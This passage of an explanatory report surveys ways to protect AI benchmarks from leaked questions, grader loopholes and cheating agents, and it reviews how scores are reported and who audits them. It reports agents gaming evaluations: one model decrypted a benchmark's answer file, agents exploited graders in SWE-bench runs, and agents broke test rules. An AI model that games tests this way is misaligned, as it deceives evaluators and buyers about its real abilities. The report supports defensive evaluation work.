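Changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose model X scored 70% on the January edition of a test and model Y scores 66% on the July edition. The July questions may be harder, so these scores don't show which model is better. If X then scores 60% on the July edition, Y is 6 points ahead on the same questions. Running Y on the January edition would be less informative because Y may have trained on those questions. Evaluators therefore have to keep rerunning old models, which becomes impossible once a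 company withdraws them.

New questions can also be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's 448 science questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates updates to MMBench, a test of how well models understand images. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

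The software first works out what kinds of pictures each task in the original test uses, then searches the web for similar ones. A model checks the first ten results of each search, and if fewer than seven suit the task, the software revises the search, up to a set limit. Other models then write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for reaching the answer with software tools. A language model that cannot see the picture reads the tools' output and answers the question, and the software keeps the question only if its answer matches the first one.

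People who checked the resulting questions found that 96% of the answers were correct. That is adequate for the six open models in the study, which scored between 74% and 83%, but would be much less so for a stronger model. If a model always lost the mark on the faulty 4% of questions, they would account for about 17% of its lost marks if it answered 80% of the sound questions correctly, but about 45% if it answered 95% correctly.

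The update kept the models in roughly the same order. Their overall scores on the old and new versions had a rank correlation of 0.83, as would happen if one of the six models moved two places and two others moved one. On individual tasks the correlation was only 0.43, so the new version is a poor substitute for the old one for measuring a particular skill. Liu and colleagues also found weaker signs of memorization on the new questions. The search favoured recently uploaded pictures, although an old picture can have a recent upload date.

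MMBench is well suited to automated updates because software tools can check many of its answers. Questions like those in GPQA need one expert to write them and another to check them, so regular updates would still be expensive.

### Rewriting the questions

An evaluator who cannot afford new questions may reword the old ones, translate them, reorder their options or add irrelevant text. A model can also generate new questions from the originals. Sun and colleagues tested 20 such methods on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first used three detection methods to select models that showed no sign of having seen the tests, then trained those models on the original questions.

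Earlier studies had usually compared overall accuracy, which can be misleading. Suppose a model answers questions 1 and 2 of a five-question test correctly, then answers questions 4 and 5 correctly after somebody rewrites the test. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but it got the same result only on question 3. The rewritten test may therefore measure something different. Sun and colleagues compared the results question by question instead, using two measures:

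fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original test, clean model on rewritten test)

resistance = 1 − H(clean model on rewritten test, contaminated model on rewritten test)

H is the share of questions on which the two sets of marks differ. In the five-question example, H is 80% and fidelity is 20%. A good method needs both high fidelity and high resistance. Leaving the test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test could give high resistance but poor fidelity.

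None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the test unchanged, and none did well on both measures. This is strong evidence against relying on rewriting alone. It also fits the finding that training on reworded puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning test, improved a model's score even on puzzles it had not seen.

The experiment was severe, though. In the milder of its two versions, the researchers mixed the test questions with 20,000 ordinary examples and trained the models for one pass over the mixture. In the other, they trained the models for three passes over the test questions alone. Both versions put the leak at the end of training, so no later training could make the models forget it. Rewriting might work better against a few copies that appeared early in a long training run. A method may also have helped on some of the five benchmarks but not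 all.

### Making the file useless for training

Benchmark publishers can mark their files with a canary string, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model produces the string, its training data probably included the file. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, uses this method. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings depend on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a company that wants the test in its training data. They also fail when somebody copies a question to a forum without the string.

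A publisher can encrypt the test file and post the key beside it, which doesn't require developers to filter anything. Web scrapers then collect only unreadable text, but researchers can still open the file. This protection ends when someone posts the readable questions. It is also weaker against agents than against scrapers, since Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers during a test.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose going further and never publishing the questions as text. A Transformer, the type of model behind most current chatbots, needs a question's text to learn from it, because training consists of predicting each piece of text from the pieces before it. To answer a question, the model first turns each piece into sets of numbers called keys and values, which it stores in a cache. It then no longer needs the text, and can write the answer using only this cache and one more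 set of numbers, the state of its second-last layer at the end of the question.

A publisher could therefore run the questions through one widely used "anchor" model and release

(cache of keys and values, second-last layer's final state, correct answer)

for each one. Only the answer would be readable. Al-Lawati and colleagues set three conditions for this to work: recovering the questions must be impractical, a model must answer about as well as it would from the text, and other models must be able to use the file too.

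All three conditions are hard to meet. Researchers have recovered text from such caches, although their attacks are much less effective on the newer designs that many current models use. Someone who can run the anchor model might not need such an attack, because they could load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that a third party could keep the anchor model private where security matters most, but that would bring back some of the dependence on a gatekeeper that their proposal is meant to avoid.

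Other models store information differently, so an evaluator would have to translate the anchor model's numbers into each model's format. In earlier experiments, similar translations lost little performance. But translation works best between models with similar designs, so a model that resembles the anchor could score higher than an equally able one that does not. For closed models, the developer would have to do the translation or give the evaluator access to the model's internals.

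Storage is a smaller problem. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, but compression might reduce this to 350 megabytes. The method does not suit most agent tests, in which each action changes what the agent sees next. It would also prevent people from reading the published questions to look for errors. The proposal comes from a position paper that draws on experiments with related techniques, so the method's effect on a real benchmark is still unknown.

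### Keeping agents away from the grader

Agents need different safeguards because they can interfere with the test itself. The most basic safeguard is to keep the grader where the agent cannot reach it. An evaluator can let the agent work in one environment, then copy only its finished work to a clean one and run the grader there. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends deleting files that reveal the solution and adding checks that the agent does not know about.

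Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, tested how much such repairs can achieve. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, it could get credit for nearly every task. It reported 219 separate flaws.

These results show how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how many published scores are false. BenchJack searches for loopholes, while an ordinary agent usually tries to do the task. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents successfully exploited the grader in at least 0.2% of CAISI's older runs on SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks on which BenchJack found an almost universal loophole.

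Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, so repeating only those attacks would have made the repairs look successful. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ways around many of the repairs. The share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

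Up to three rounds of repairs brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% on the four more secure benchmarks, which already kept agents and graders well apart or had other sound design features, such as fixed scoring rules. These were WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers; AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks; and SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack found no remaining vulnerable tasks in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a redesign if the agent and the grader share an environment.

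A result of zero means only that this auditor found nothing more, and a stronger agent may find something later. Closing loopholes also does not fix other faults. SWE-bench Pro was among the four successes, but about 30% of its public tasks have faulty tests or descriptions.

The project also produced a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers to use before release, covering topics such as isolation, permissions and whether a model judge can be manipulated. Audits for loopholes suit this stage because the auditor does not have to solve the tasks. Wrong answer keys and unfair tests are harder to catch before release. OpenAI found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified only after a strong model had attempted the tasks dozens of times.

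### Reading what the agent did

Even with a secure grader, an agent may look up an answer or ignore a rule. CAISI therefore recommends reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Reading them all takes too long, and spot checks can miss rare behaviour, so CAISI uses several models to flag suspicious runs and people to check the results. It began with models that flagged too much, then used their mistakes and disagreements to improve the instructions. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution.

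CAISI also changed its rules. Its old instructions for the security test CVE-Bench prohibited agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability. That ruled out downloading the target software's source code, which human researchers often do. The new rules allow this but still prohibit looking up a published analysis. CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they intend to enforce, because an unenforced rule puts models that obey it at a disadvantage.

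Blocking all internet access during tests would prevent some cheating but could make a model look less capable than it is in ordinary use. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved websites. Clear rules also help somewhat. A standard instruction not to cheat reduced cheating attempts on Cybench by more than 40%.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) check scores after a test has finished. They rerun the grader on the agent's saved work, trace where the values in its answer came from, compare the agent's claim of success with the outcome, and repeat the task five times. Model judges help label the evidence, but fixed rules decide the result. The findings appear beside the original score, which doesn't change.

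The researchers applied these checks to 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and only 19 (22.6%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met all four. Every model had some passes with no sign that it had worked out the answer. Some recorded passes scored zero when the researchers reran the benchmark's own grader.

The rejected passes did not necessarily involve cheating. A pass fails the first check if the grader cannot run on the saved files, and the last if the five repeats give different results. Unstable results were the main reason for rejecting passes on Terminal-Bench. An agent that can solve a task 80% of the time would pass all five repeats only about a third of the time, so the stability check is more useful to a company that needs an agent to succeed every time than to someone who wants to know whether it can do the task at all.

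The method needs saved transcripts and access to the grader, and the repeated runs are expensive. The other checks are much cheaper because they use files that evaluators already have. They can also expose problems in old scores. For example, the SWE-bench project publishes agents' transcripts, so outsiders could check how a loophole in the task files had affected the leaderboard.

### Publishing more than a score

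Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a general rule for reporting. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, any requirements that the tests depend on but the tasks don't state, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. The developer would also report a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

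OpenAI announced that 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty but did not publish its verdict on each task. From a score of 80.9%, a reader can work out only that the model solved between 77% and 97% of the other 418. With the list of faulty tasks and the model's result on each task, anyone could calculate the exact figure. A score on the 418 tasks would be almost as precise as one on all 500, with a standard error of about 2 points instead of 1.8 for a score of 80%.

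Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for competitors' models and did not explain how it had built or checked the test. Outsiders cannot verify such a score or tell whether a gain of 4.6 points is large.

Some companies mention problems in notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement acknowledged evidence that models had memorized parts of SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic disclosed a similar concern about SWE-bench tests when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. These notes help, but readers still can't tell how much the score would change without the affected tasks. The audit trail is only a proposal, and companies that adopt it might publish long documents that few buyers read.

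Publishing the test settings can prevent simpler mistakes. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. It learned this from their transcripts because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly say which setting to use. CAISI recommends that benchmark makers state what agents may use and which rules apply.

Error bars are useful even when the settings match. In the study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, Sediqin and colleagues found that a model's score could differ by as much as 6 points depending on which run a developer reported. An average over several runs would be more reliable but would cost correspondingly more. Error bars still would not show that the same leaked answers had helped the model in every run.

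A good report can also warn readers when a benchmark is no longer useful. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but that recommendation lasted only five months.

Benchmark makers could instead decide in advance when to retire a test. They might stop using it to compare leading models once known faults could account for half of the best model's lost marks. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified would reach that point at a score of about 67%. At 80.9%, the faults would account for 86% of its lost marks. Such a rule would work only with regular audits to find the faults. The test could remain in use for weaker models.

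### Who runs the test

Developers can test their own models more thoroughly than anyone else, because they can search the training data, turn off safety filters and use as much computing power as they like. But they also profit from high scores and choose which results to publish.

Outside evaluators have less access than developers and usually less money. Their results have still shown that some claims were less impressive than they first seemed, such as the FrontierMath score that OpenAI first announced for o3. An evaluator that depends on a developer for payment or access may hesitate to publish a bad result. A contract can reduce this risk by giving the evaluator control over publication. Epoch AI had that control when xAI paid it to test Grok 4, but METR did not when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

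Government institutes do not need income from the companies they test, and they may get access that other outsiders lack. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government before release, and CAISI will lead the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI has also disclosed mistakes in its own test settings, which helps other evaluators avoid them.

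However, government testing is not always open to public scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish a model-evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be security reasons for withholding parts of the framework, but buyers cannot check a company's claims against a government evaluation whose methods and results are secret.

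### What the US auditors will check

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board.

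Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

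The commitment does not cover benchmark claims. The White House describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could confirm that a company's safety controls work without checking the scores in its launch announcements. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities, including risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity, so an auditor might examine the tests behind a safety decision. But the reported terms do not require anyone to verify the coding or mathematics scores that companies use to sell their models.

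### Faults and repairs compared

In the following table, "measured" means that researchers have tested a repair's effect, whether or not it worked.

| Fault | Repair | Evidence | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Held-out test | Indirect: new versions of old tests have exposed inflated scores | Until the questions leak or developers tune models to the scores |
| Leaked questions | Regular new questions | Measured on one image test: overall order largely kept | Until new models train on them |
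| Leaked questions | Rewritten questions | Measured: none of 20 methods helped on all five benchmarks | Unreliable from the start |
| Leaked questions | Canary strings and encryption | In use, but effect unclear | Until someone copies the readable questions |
| Leaked questions | Contamination-resistant files | Only proposed | Until someone recovers the questions |
| Unequal practice | Same training for every model before the test | Measured: rankings on different benchmarks agree more | As long as evaluators can train the models |
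| Wrong keys and unfair tests | Expert audits guided by models' answers | Measured: audits found faults that earlier reviews had missed | Corrections last, but better models may expose more faults |
| Loopholes in graders | Separate graders and repeated security audits | Measured: vulnerable tasks fell below 10% on four of ten benchmarks | Until an agent finds a new loophole |
| Cheating during the test | Clear rules and transcript review | Measured: a standard rule cut runs with an attempt from 33.0% to 18.6% | Needs checking with each new model |
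| Lucky results | Repeated runs and error bars | Measured: single runs of one benchmark differed by up to 6 points | Needs repeating for each new model |
| Incomplete reporting | Audit trail with every score | Only proposed | As long as people keep auditing the benchmark |
| Outdated tests | Retirement rules set in advance | Only proposed | Depends on regular audits |
| Developers' interest in high scores | Independent evaluators | Individual cases: some outside scores were much lower | As long as evaluators keep their access, funding and freedom to publish |
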